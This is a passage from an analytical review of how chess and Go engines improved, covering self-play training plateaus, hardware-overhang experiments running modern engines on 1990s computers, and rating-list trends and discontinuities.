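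The largest Oware networks predicted the results of these endings better than small networks, but they predicted openings worse. Their forecasts for openings improved early in training and later deteriorated. Accurate forecasts matter more in openings, where good play is crucial, than in these endings, where even an unguided search can solve the nearly empty board. Neumann and Gros suspect that the networks forget openings because the right forecast for an opening keeps changing as play improves, while the one for an ending stays the same.

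That explanation is still tentative. In 2022 they blamed the encoding of Oware positions, and noted that testing each new network before using it, as AlphaGo Zero did, fixed a similar problem in a toy game. The pattern is harder to see in checkers, and removing late moves from the Oware training data doesn't solve the problem. Chess and Go games don't usually end on nearly empty boards, so their networks may avoid this failure.

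### A plateau in chess on a small budget

Programmers can also get more from the same compute by changing the training loop. KataGo is the best-known example in Go. It searches most moves quickly and only a random minority in full, which produces more finished games to learn from. It starts with a small, fast network and moves to larger ones. It also trains more often on positions where the search results differed greatly from the network's predictions, and it trains the network to make extra predictions that aren't needed for play but help it learn useful features.

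In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tried many of these methods in a chess program that trained from random weights for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the machine for the final run cost about $43. The network, which has 6.3 million weights, rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on a scale based on Stockfish 13 with fixed numbers of nodes.

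The small starting network and the focus on surprising positions became part of the final program. Mixing quick and full searches didn't work in chess. The quick searches used 43 per cent of the search budget, but the program discarded most of the training information they could have provided about choosing moves. Chess games are also shorter than Go games, so finishing more of them helped less. Braun also trained a controller to give each position only as much search as it needed. The resulting moves agreed better with those of a deep search for about the same amount of computation, yet programs trained this way were 60 to 100 Elo weaker, possibly because the positions with the least search added little to what the network had already learned.

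Braun then trained the program for longer, but its rating rose more and more slowly. Ratings flattened similarly with 64 and 400 searches per move. He estimates that more of the same training might add tens of Elo, but not hundreds. The top of the Stockfish 13 scale is about 400 Elo higher, so the program was not near the limit of how well chess can be played.

He lists four changes as the most plausible next tests: a much larger network, more search during self-play, fewer repeated uses of each training position, and a larger store of past positions. His own experiments offer uneven support for them:

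- **A larger network** had already drawn level with the old one without overtaking it. But Braun had set it up to copy the old network's predictions, which may have held it back, and he trained it only briefly.
- **More search** has the most direct support. At 600 visits, the search picked the same move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72 per cent of positions, so deeper searches could still provide better examples. They would also mean fewer games for the same compute.
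- **Less repetition** looks less promising. Using each position 4, 6.25 or 8 times gave similar strength in short tests.
- **A larger store** would keep more varied positions, but more of them would come from older, weaker versions of the program. Braun did not test this change separately.

He also trained a network 13 times smaller on the main program's data. With 100,000 searches per move, it rated 2,873, slightly below the full network's 2,925 with 1,000 searches. Searching 100 times as much therefore roughly made up for the smaller network, but used much more compute per move.

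### Why learning curves flatten

The surest way to tell whether an engine has reached the limit of a game is to play it against a perfect opponent. In Connect Four, ratings rose in a straight line until the agents were within 10 Elo of a perfect solver, and Jones's best Hex agents roughly matched MoHex. The plateaus in both cases were caused by the limits of the games. Nobody has a perfect opponent for chess, shogi or full-board Go, so a plateau there could also come from the data, the network or the training method.

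To test how much the training data mattered, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger than the self-play program at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program overtook it in strength within 24 hours. The human games had limited what a network of the same design could learn.

Some chess networks learn from data produced by another engine. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have reached grandmaster level without searching during play, after training on 10 million human games annotated by Stockfish 16. Stockfish did the search in advance to produce the training data. The mix of training positions matters as well as their number. Neumann and Gros point out that these networks did better on chess puzzles when every position appeared equally often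 in training than when positions appeared as often as they do in human games.

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) doubled the Stockfish-scored training data four times, from 23 million to 375 million positions, and gained 80, 93, 82 and 29 Elo. His ratings are uncertain by about 100 Elo, so the slowdown in the last doubling may be partly noise. Making the same kind of network 3.3 times larger added only 52 Elo. Self-play on two desktop computers then failed to improve his best network. One method seemed to gain 47 Elo, but it was 24 to 41 Elo behind in a 400-game rematch. He concludes that a closed system can't raise its own ceiling without an outside source of truth. But AlphaGo Zero and Braun's program improved from random play with the rules as their only such source, so the failure probably reflects the small scale of his experiment, a possibility he acknowledges.

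The network's design can also limit an engine's strength. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of earlier layers, gained over 600 Elo. Using one network to both choose moves and predict the winner, instead of two, gained about 600 more.

A flaw in the training method is harder to spot, because the loop can amplify it. An early version of Braun's program left out noisy positions from very long endings, and searched them less, to stop them dominating the training data. The program then failed to learn how to convert winning positions, and about 30 per cent of its games hit the move limit without a result. It had to estimate the results of those games, and the bad estimates went back into training and made the endgame play even worse.

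AlphaZero's strength in chess levelled off below perfect play. It led Stockfish 8 by 100 Elo in the first match and 52 in the second, and Stockfish has since gained about 350 Elo on independent lists. AlphaGo Zero was also far from perfect at Go. Search would add nothing to a network that already chose a perfect move every time, but after 40 days of training, search still raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo over the network alone.

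## Running new engines on old hardware, and old engines on new

Testers can measure the value of better software by running programs from different years on equal hardware, then giving the weaker one more time until the two play equally well. The factor by which its time must increase is the newer software's compute-equivalent gain. Swapping programs between old and new machines also tests for a hardware overhang, in which existing hardware could support much higher performance if better software were available.

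### Christiano's two matches

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of this experiment. He wanted to know how easily research improves software, as a guide to what might happen if AI systems greatly increased the research going into AI. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he divides engine progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The last part, which is the hardest to measure, includes pruning rules that help only in very deep searches and so would have been useless in 1995.

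Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one:

1. Run the old engine on a computer of its own time, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on a modern computer, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

Let $C_{\text{old}}(R)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(R)$ be the compute that each engine needs to play at rating $R$. The compute-equivalent gain at that rating is

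$$G(R) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(R)}{C_{\text{new}}(R)}$$

The first match measures $G$ at the old engine's level, and the second measures it at the new engine's level. If the new software made every node worth a hundred old ones, both matches would give $G = 100$. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine wins with 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software there improved by a factor of 100 at the job the old engine was built for, and the other factor of 100 is adaptation to bigger machines.

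The separation isn't perfect. Few people still write engines for slow computers, so the first match understates what research on such engines could have achieved. Christiano therefore wanted to use whichever modern engine plays best on a tiny machine. An old program may also have limits that its author had no reason to remove, such as a maximum size for its hash table, and these appear in the second match as a lack of adaptation. Christiano also asked for memory to match the period, and preferred to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned knowledge if making them took more compute than the old engine's programmers could have obtained.

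### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post by hippke on the online forum LessWrong, had already done something close to the first match, with Garry Kasparov's rating in place of an old engine. It simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower copies of itself and several older engines, then used old benchmarks to link each search speed to a processor and a year. The memory stayed the same throughout, which is unrealistic for the oldest machines.

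When limited to 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish 8 played at about 2850, Kasparov's rating. A 100 MHz Intel 486, on sale in 1994, runs about 70 million per second. By this estimate, a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat him in a match. The largest overhang was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. It was smaller on even older machines, where hippke thought no program could do very much.

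In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke moved the estimated year when Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997, by using its measured speeds on old processors instead of the processors' instruction rates. Engines on ordinary computers actually reached that level around 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years. hippke warns, however, that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few.

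The new numbers support an earlier date than 1997. In hippke's series of halvings, Stockfish 8 needed about 85,000 nodes per move to play at Kasparov's rating. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 is listed at 6,200 nodes a second, so it would have searched that many in 14 seconds. A classical game allows about three minutes per move, enough for 1.1 million nodes, which corresponds to a rating of about 3200 in the series. The chart behind the 1997 date therefore seems to be based on old computers having only a second or two per move.

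Stockfish's developers made a similar estimate in the release notes for version 11. They reckoned that on four modern cores it would be on a par with the human champion even if the champion had 1,000 times as long to think. A four-core machine of the time searched roughly 8 million nodes a second by hippke's figures, and a thousandth of that is close to the speed of the 1995 Pentium. But parity with the champion would mean a rating some 350 points below 3200, and version 11 was about 150 Elo stronger than version 8. Either the developers were cautious or the engine rating lists run a few hundred points high compared with the human scale.

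The overhang was smaller for Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network was designed for graphics processors. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament speed, and Stockfish 8 needed half as much compute to reach the same rating. Some old machines couldn't run a large network at all.

### Old engines on new computers

For the opposite experiment, hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* first compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closed 189 Elo of the gap. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and hippke assumed without testing that longer games would give similar results.

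Versions released eight years apart are close enough in strength for both to score some points. Rebel 6.0, from the 1990s, had lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so hippke rented a server and played 1,911 more. Rebel drew 18, all as White, and lost the rest, which put Stockfish 13 ahead by 941 ± 63 Elo.

Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 under similar conditions, which puts Rebel at 2689 on the modern machine. In 1996, Rebel was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. About 200 times the compute had added only 274 Elo, or 36 per doubling. This gain is the least certain number in the experiment, because the two ratings come from different lists with different zero points. If the lists were misaligned by up to 150 points in either direction, the true gain could be anywhere from about 120 to 420 Elo, before counting the error in the match result.

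A direct comparison between two engines doesn't rely on the rating lists. Rebel searching 16 million nodes per move was about as strong as Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, so Stockfish needed 800 times fewer nodes. On hippke's laptop, Rebel took 21 seconds per move and Stockfish took 0.026 seconds.

The factor of 800 applies at Rebel's level of play and would be far higher at Stockfish's. To make up 941 Elo at 36 per doubling, Rebel would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times the compute. At the usual 70 Elo per doubling, it would need about 11,000 times. Nobody can run a match to check these estimates, and if Rebel's gains kept shrinking, it might never catch up. Even 11,000 is 14 times the factor at Rebel's level, so adaptation to bigger machines probably accounts for a substantial part of the progress since Rebel.

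Another test used even larger time odds. In *The future of computer chess* (mclane, syzygy and jefk, 2025), a forum debate over whether engines have improved through software or hardware, syzygy cites a match on 2020 hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, and an April 2020 version of Stockfish, which did not yet have a neural network. Each engine used one core, and Stockfish won easily even though Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think. By syzygy's estimate, single-core speed rose less than tenfold in those 15 years, so at this level of play the software gain was at least 100 times the hardware gain.

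### Time odds between recent versions of Stockfish

The best data on how the gain changes with the level of play come from the match between Stockfish 14 and 17, in which the developers gave version 14 up to eight times as much time. The table shows version 17's lead in Elo, and the times listed are base times for a whole game.

| Time for version 17 | Openings | Equal time | 4× for version 14 | 6× | 8× |
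|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | unbalanced | 165 | 42 | 7 | −18 |
| 10 s | ordinary | 108 | 11 | −5 | −15 |
| 60 s | unbalanced | 164 | 88 | 63 | 46 |
| 60 s | ordinary | 72 | 19 | 12 | 7 |

In the fast games, version 14 played evenly with its opponent when it had about six times as much time, which matches the speed-up claimed in the Stockfish 17 release notes.

In the slower games, the developers estimated the multiple at 16 but did not test it. Version 17 was still ahead at eight times, the largest multiple they tried. From unbalanced openings, its lead fell from 88 Elo at four times to 46 at eight. Another drop of that size would leave a lead of about 4 Elo, so 16 is a reasonable extrapolation. It is probably a little low, since gains from extra time tend to shrink.

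The same change in software was therefore worth 2.6 doublings of compute in fast games and about 4 in slower ones. The gain depends strongly on the level of play, even though these versions came out only a few years apart and neither was written for 1990s hardware. Unlike an Elo lead, the compute multiple needed for equal strength doesn't shrink just because draws become more common. It is also the same under any rating formula that gives evenly matched opponents equal ratings.

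### Carlini's Pentium Pro

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tested the overhang by running modern chess software on a used desktop computer with a 200 MHz Intel Pentium Pro and 64 MB of memory. He published the results in November 2026. The processor went on sale in November 1995, and the whole machine would have cost about four or five thousand dollars.

Carlini had language models write the code, including a minimal operating system that fits on a floppy disk. The operating system starts the computer and loads the chess engine. The engine then receives positions over a network, searches until its time runs out, and sends back a move.

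Carlini adapted two engines, Crafty 11.13 and Stockfish. He compared Crafty 11.13, a competitive engine from 1996, with a modernised version that had newer search methods and a small neural evaluation. Notarianni (2026), in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi*, identifies the Stockfish version as 17. Carlini's first port only made Stockfish work with 32-bit arithmetic and fit into 64 MB. He then adjusted its algorithms and tuned them to the Pentium Pro.

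| Engine | Computer | 1 s per move | 10 s per move | 30 s per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | – |
| Crafty, modernised | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | – |
| Stockfish, plain port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | – |
| Stockfish, tuned | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | modern Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | – | – |

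At one second per move, the tuned Stockfish on the old computer was rated 232 Elo points higher than the 1996 Crafty on the new one. When Carlini matched new software on the old machine against old software on the new one, the new software won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5, a lead of about 320 Elo points.

Adaptation to modern hardware can weaken an engine on old hardware. Stockfish is much stronger than Crafty on modern computers, but with one second per move on the Pentium Pro, its plain port rated 222 points below the modernised Crafty. Tuning the port added 350 Elo, as much as giving the plain port about six times as long to think. At ten seconds per move, tuning added 169 Elo, as much as giving it roughly four times as long. In 2021 hippke had guessed that running Stockfish 8 unchanged on old hardware wasted "a factor of few", and Carlini's results suggest that this was about right.

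Carlini extrapolated his headline rating of 3300 ± 87 for classical games, because one computer can't play enough games at several minutes per move to measure a rating. He starts from 3180 at 30 seconds per move and assumes about six minutes per move in classical games, including thinking during the opponent's turn. A gain of 70 Elo for each tripling of time would bring the rating to about 3350, and he subtracts 50 for diminishing returns.

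He describes the gain as 70 Elo per tripling across the range he tested, but his measurements give about 125 per tripling between 1 and 10 seconds and 71 between 10 and 30, so the gain was already shrinking. If it then shrank by 14 per cent per doubling, as it did for Komodo and Stockfish, the step from 30 seconds to six minutes would add about 110 Elo and put the engine at 3290. A central estimate of 3300 is therefore sensible, but the margin of 87 is too narrow. It is hardly wider than the margin at 30 seconds, even though the extrapolation depends on the 71-point gain, which is the difference between two ratings with margins of about 80 points each.

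The comparison with Kasparov also depends on the zero point of the scale. Carlini puts the best engines on ordinary 1996 hardware at roughly 2300. Yet in his tests, the 1996 Crafty reached 2383 with ten seconds per move, and by the same 14 per cent rule it would reach about 2650 with three minutes. If the 2300 is on the same scale as Kasparov's rating, Carlini's test ratings could be some 350 points too high. The tuned Stockfish would then be about 2950 on the human scale. That is still above Kasparov's rating of just under 2800, but it implies a score of about 70 per cent against him, not the 90 per cent Carlini expects. Notarianni stresses that nobody has played this match.

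Carlini's 3300 is higher than hippke's estimate of about 3000 for Stockfish 8 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, even though the Pentium II is a faster chip. Stockfish gained about 350 Elo between versions 8 and 18 on one rating list with slower games. The tuning also helped, and the longer thinking time would account for some of the difference. Carlini's results suggest that software for very slow machines still had plenty of room for improvement in 2020, at least on a Pentium Pro, although hippke suspected at the time that it was running into diminishing returns.

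### Why no single percentage divides the credit

Carlini credits software with 720 of the 1,335 Elo gained since 1996, or 54 per cent. The 720 matches what Crafty gained from modernisation on the Pentium Pro at one second per move, and the other 615 is what the 1996 version gained from moving to the Ryzen. Replacing the modernised Crafty with the tuned Stockfish would raise the software gain to 847 Elo and its share to 58 per cent.

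Both calculations add two upgrades that start from the same point. Making the upgrades one after the other can give a different answer depending on the order. The table combines hippke's ratings for Rebel with a point from the Stockfish 8 series at which search is cut by the same factor of 200.

| | Old compute | 200× compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6.0 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2870 | 3302 |

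The total gain is 887 Elo. Upgrading the hardware first adds 274 Elo and the new software then adds 613, so software accounts for 69 per cent of the gain. If the software is upgraded first, its share falls to 51 per cent, because it adds about 455 Elo and the hardware then adds 432. The shares differ because the same hardware upgrade adds 158 Elo more to Stockfish than to Rebel. Neither cause alone produces those 158 points, which correspond to Christiano's third part, software better adapted to bigger computers. The exact figure is unreliable because the ratings come from different lists and the Stockfish series comes from self-play, but software's share will depend on the order of the upgrades whenever one engine gains more from extra compute than the other.

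The share also depends on the unit and the period:

| Comparison | Measured in | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to 13 (8 years) | Elo, developers' own tests | 70% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 (8 years) | Elo, CCRL list | 50% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 (8 years) | doublings of compute | 63% |
| Rebel 6.0 to Stockfish 13 (about 25 years) | Elo | 77% |
| Rebel 6.0 to Stockfish 13 (about 25 years) | doublings of compute | 56% |
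| Fruit 2.1 to Stockfish of 2020 (15 years) | doublings of compute, one core | over 75% |

In the first two rows, faster hardware accounts for the same 189 Elo, but the total gain is 631 Elo in the developers' tests and 379 on the CCRL list. The rows in doublings compare the software's compute-equivalent gain with the growth in hardware speed. Stockfish's software gain was equivalent to 32 times as much compute, or five doublings, while hardware became 8 times as fast, or three doublings.

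Hardware explains about half of the Elo gained over 10 years and 22 per cent over 25, by hippke's estimate. The share falls because an old engine gains less and less from extra compute. Over a longer period, compute can close less of the gap between old and new engines, and more of it is attributed to software. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that hardware mattered less in the 1990s. Because the share depends on the length of the period, hippke concluded that a fixed percentage was "not a good answer".

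Forecasters can avoid dividing the credit between hardware and software by estimating the return they need at today's level of play, whether that is the compute-equivalent gain or the Elo gained per doubling of compute.

### Compute hidden in modern software

One objection to Carlini's experiment is that some of the software on his Pentium Pro could not have been made in 1996. According to the Stockfish 17 release notes, data from Leela Chess Zero is essential for training Stockfish's neural networks. Leela produces that data by self-play on graphics processors far more powerful than any computer a chess programmer had in 1996. The Pentium Pro only runs the finished network, which takes less computation than generating the data or training the network.

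Cheap training would not get round this. Even Braun's $43 training run took more arithmetic than a Pentium Pro could do in many years.

Whether the objection matters depends on the question. A hardware overhang is about what a machine can run, so it doesn't matter where the network came from. In fact, hippke was interested in overhangs because an AI that took enormous compute to create might then run on many ordinary machines. The objection is serious if the question is whether a brilliant programmer could have beaten Kasparov with a Pentium Pro in 1996, because the programmer would have needed the network's weights as well as the ideas. It is most serious for Christiano's question about the returns to research. He warned that including knowledge made with large computers could greatly overstate what human research achieved.

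Stockfish's neural network accounts for only a small part of the software gain in chess. Stockfish 8, which played at Kasparov's level on hippke's simulated 1990s hardware, had no neural network, and neither did the Stockfish that beat Fruit with a thousandth of the time. Version 12, the first with a network, was 174 to 217 Elo stronger than version 11 in the developers' tournaments at 5 seconds per game. Older versions gained roughly 150 Elo per doubling of compute in those games, so the improvement is worth one or two doublings, compared with at least ten between Fruit and the Stockfish of 2020. The network might be worth more or less on a Pentium Pro, which lacks the instructions that modern processors use to run it quickly.

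The objection is much stronger in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, running on one core with one playout per move, holds a strong amateur rank on a public server, and that older engines can't reach that rank even on large clusters. If so, the second of Christiano's matches has no finite answer in Go. The commenter concluded that the experiment would mostly measure neural network training, which old hardware could not have done. Christiano replied that he was looking for a pattern across different kinds of software. If doubling the research doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks, and if such returns proved rare, he would be more sceptical.

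Even without its network, Stockfish would still benefit from modern compute, because its developers use compute to decide which changes to keep. Volunteers lend them processors for test games, and at its peak in 2019 the testing system had 17,466 cores playing 25,600 games a minute. A single computer playing one-minute games nonstop would need almost 18 days to play that many. Many of the changes that pass are worth only a few Elo each, and a programmer with one machine could not have distinguished their effects from chance.

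This was one of the points on which mclane and colleagues disagreed. Christopher Whittington argued that most software progress was possible only because of faster machines and larger memories. For a fair test, he wanted Stockfish limited to 64 kilobytes of memory for its tables, though he thought it would probably still win. Another participant, syzygy, replied that a Stockfish without a neural network would run perfectly well on a 2005 computer and crush that year's engines. But syzygy agreed that hardware had made the progress possible, through the internet and the ability to test changes in large numbers of fast games. No experiment has yet shown how strong a modern engine would be if its developers could have tested it only on 1990s computers.

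## Decades of ratings: the trend and the jumps

Rating lists record how strong the best engines became while hardware, software and the number of programmers all changed together. The effects of these changes can't be cleanly separated, as they can in an experiment that changes one thing in a single engine and holds the rest fixed. But the lists are the best evidence on whether progress came steadily or in jumps.

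### The Swedish list

The longest consistent record for chess comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). Its members play programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament time controls, and their ratings are based on thousands of games. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the rating of the list's year-end leader rose fairly smoothly by about 50 Elo a year from 1985 to 2007. By the Elo formula, a gain of that size raises the odds of winning against a fixed opponent by about a third each year.

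Elo ratings rose in a straight line while hardware grew exponentially, but this is poor evidence that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of Elo. If hardware speed doubled every two years, there were 11 doublings between 1985 and 2007. With fixed software, Komodo and Stockfish gained about 14 per cent less from each doubling than from the one before. At that rate, the eleventh doubling would have added little more than a fifth as much as the first. Better software must have made up the difference, either by adding strength of its own or by getting more out of each doubling.

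The list's hardware also changed in steps. In 2007, the programs on it still ran on a 1,200 MHz Athlon, a chip from 2000. As long as the testers kept the same machine, any rise in ratings came from software alone. When they replaced it, the programs gained several years of hardware progress at once.

### Ratings against compute

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of compute directly by plotting the strength of historical programs against the compute they used. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The ratings come from games against humans up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They measured compute as the number of positions examined per second. For Go, they estimated each program's strength from the rank of its human opponents and the handicap it received, and measured compute in arithmetic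 operations per second.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main regression | 31 | 104 |
| Rise in rating per year | 38 Elo | 84 Elo |
| Growth in compute per year | 38% | 95% |
| Elo per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
| Elo per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| Variance in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |

They conclude that linear progress takes exponentially more compute, and contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume. But the contrast depends on the unit used to measure progress. A gain of 242 Elo per tenfold increase in compute means the odds of winning grow as compute to the power of 242/400, or about 0.6, which is a power law.

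A more serious problem is that software improved in the same years. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds $a$ Elo, that better software adds $b$ Elo a year, and that the logarithm (base 10) of compute rises by $g$ a year. If compute rises steadily, a regression that leaves out software finds a gain per tenfold compute of about

$$a + \frac{b}{g}$$

For chess, $g$ is 0.14, so compute took about seven years to grow tenfold, and the regression's estimate of the gain from that growth includes seven years of software progress. If software added 10 Elo a year, the true gain from compute would be 171 Elo per tenfold increase, or 51 per doubling. At 20 Elo a year, it would be 99, or 30 per doubling. The bias is smaller in Go, where compute grew tenfold every three and a half years.

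The share of variance in ratings that compute explains doesn't help separate the effects of compute and software, because the calendar year alone accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of chess compute. Even if compute had no effect and software added the same number of points every year, compute would still appear to explain about 88 per cent of the variation in ratings.

As a check, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in rating with changes in compute from one program to the next, which removes the shared trend. The estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 Elo to 93 in chess and from 246 to 209 in Go, which would imply that software added about 21 Elo a year in chess and 11 in Go. Both estimates fell, as the bias predicts, but the chess estimate is very weak. Its 95 per cent interval runs from below zero to about 200 Elo, and the typical error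 in predicting a single change in rating is over 1,700 Elo, which suggests a problem with the data.

Measuring compute by the number of positions searched can also bias the chess result the other way, because better software that searches fewer positions per second is counted as using less compute. By this measure, AlphaZero would have had about a thousandth of Stockfish's compute.

Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing out that engineers in these fields run experiments showing that more compute improves results, and that owners spend large sums on it. Both are good reasons to think that compute helps, but neither shows that the slope is right. They also say that compute's share includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so their estimate of 73 Elo per doubling is best read as the joint gain from more compute and the software that came with it. It can be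 used for forecasting if compute and software keep growing together, but not for predicting the effect of a sudden hardware purchase.

### Grace's estimate of the software share

Grace instead estimated the total gain, subtracted what hardware should have contributed, and attributed the rest to software. Across the areas she surveyed, gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, so software accounted for a third to a half of the total.

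Grace put total progress in chess at about 50 Elo a year over four decades, but hardware's share was harder to estimate. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated in a 1991 book that a sixfold increase in speed adds one more ply of search, worth about 200 Elo, or 77 per doubling. They supported this by showing that the best programs had gained 200 points for each extra ply between 1978 and 1989. Grace objected that this would leave almost no room for software progress in those years, a problem that also affects the later regression. The rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 Elo for doubling processor speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. She judged the evidence noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

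Better software raised ratings even on equal hardware. Among engines using the same number of processors, Komodo, the strongest in 2013, was rated 256 points above the best of early 2006.

Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, the head start given to a weaker player to make the game fair, and amateur ranks are one stone apart. Zen, a leading program, rose by nearly one rank a year on a public server between 2009 and 2013. Doubling the hardware added about 100 Elo at middle levels of play and less at higher levels. Grace again took this to be consistent with hardware contributing about half of the total improvement.

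An older series of Go results looked much less smooth. Until 2000, the winner of an annual computer tournament could play for prizes against strong teenage trainees, with a large handicap in the program's favour. The smallest winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not improve in three other years. Since the handicaps changed in steps of two stones, even steady progress would have looked somewhat uneven.

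Grace concluded that progress in both games was fairly consistent over periods of a few years, except in chess after 2008, when one large jump was followed by several years of almost no gain. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her range for the share of progress due to software, but with "low confidence" and without adding data from after 2013.

The stall in chess has since ended, and Stockfish gained 47 Elo a year on the CCRL list between 2013 and 2021. That list adjusts for hardware, so software alone was improving engines almost as fast as hardware and software together had before 2007. In tests of old engines on new computers, software accounted for between 50 and 77 per cent of the improvement, above most of Grace's range. In Go, engines had been gaining a stone a year, but neural networks ended that trend within two years of her survey.

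### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts, a project that researches how AI might develop, has looked for sudden jumps in the history of many technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures them in years of previous progress. If a new record is $\Delta R$ above the last one, the earlier trend was $r$ per year and $\Delta t$ years have passed since the last record, the size of the discontinuity is

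$$\frac{\Delta R}{r} - \Delta t$$

Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in only 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one robust if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks an established trend. A burst of progress that only makes up for a long stall doesn't count.

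An advantage of measuring in years is that the result is often the same in different units. When a rating rises linearly, the corresponding odds grow exponentially, and a new record is the same number of years ahead of either trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans and explosives, and finds a substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. The researchers picked cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general should be lower. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no substantial discontinuity on the SSDF rating list between 1984 and 2018, meaning no jump equal to 10 or more years of progress at the previous rate. The only jump it considers notable came in 2008 and equalled four years of progress.

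Another page, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, puts the same jump at "a bit over five years". The two figures agree if the smaller one excludes the year that had passed since the previous record. At the earlier rate, a little over five years of progress amounts to nearly 300 Elo.

Part of the jump came from a change in testing hardware. The SSDF moved some programs to a new computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, which raised ratings by an average of 120 points. A new engine, Deep Rybka 3, also took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1 on the SSDF list. Ratings jumped at the same time on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so Grace concluded that the engine and the computer had each caused a large part of the rise. Without the 120 points, the discontinuity would be only about two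 years.

### Jumps in chess

The same method gives rough sizes for the other well-known jumps in chess ratings. AI Impacts did not calculate these sizes, which depend on the earlier trend chosen for comparison.

| Event | Gain in Elo | Years ahead of trend | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 450 over home programs | about 9 | compute |
| AlphaZero, 2017–18 | 52 to 100 over Stockfish 8 | 1 or less | new method and compute |
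| Stockfish 12 with NNUE, 2020 | about 130 over Stockfish 11 | 1 to 2 | new method |

Deep Blue never appeared on the SSDF list. It beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo, but with only six games its true lead could be anywhere between about −140 and +310. Home programs passed Kasparov's peak rating in 2006, so Deep Blue was about nine years ahead of them. At 50 Elo a year, that gives the 450 Elo in the table.

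That lead came from hardware. Deep Blue's special chips examined 200 million positions a second, and its designers had planned on gaining 200 Elo for every tenfold increase in speed. By their rule, a lead of 450 Elo takes about 180 times the speed. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to all their chess programs gives a rating of about 3090 at Deep Blue's speed, while the match result gives about 2850. Deep Blue was therefore no stronger than expected for its compute, and perhaps weaker. Thompson and colleagues also found that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. Nine years after Deep Blue, home users got the same level of play at an ordinary price.

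AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the trend in chess when it first beat Stockfish. Its 100-point lead equals two years of progress at 50 Elo a year, but the Stockfish it played was already a year old. Its smaller lead in the second match did not put it ahead of the trend, even before allowing for its specialised chips. It looked like a much bigger break than its rating suggests because it learned chess so quickly and without human games. In shogi its lead was about 400 Elo, but shogi has no rating series like the SSDF's to convert that into years.

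People who call AlphaZero a discontinuity sometimes mean that one system could play several games well. AI Impacts has not investigated this claim, but it asks whether anyone had previously worked toward that goal, since performance can easily jump on a measure nobody was trying to improve.

NNUE, a new evaluation function, raised Stockfish by about 130 Elo in a single release, without requiring faster computers for playing. The release came less than eight months after the previous one, and Stockfish had been gaining 79 Elo a year in the developers' own tests. The jump therefore put it one year ahead of the earlier trend, or up to two years ahead based on the larger gains the developers measured in very fast games.

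### Jumps in Go

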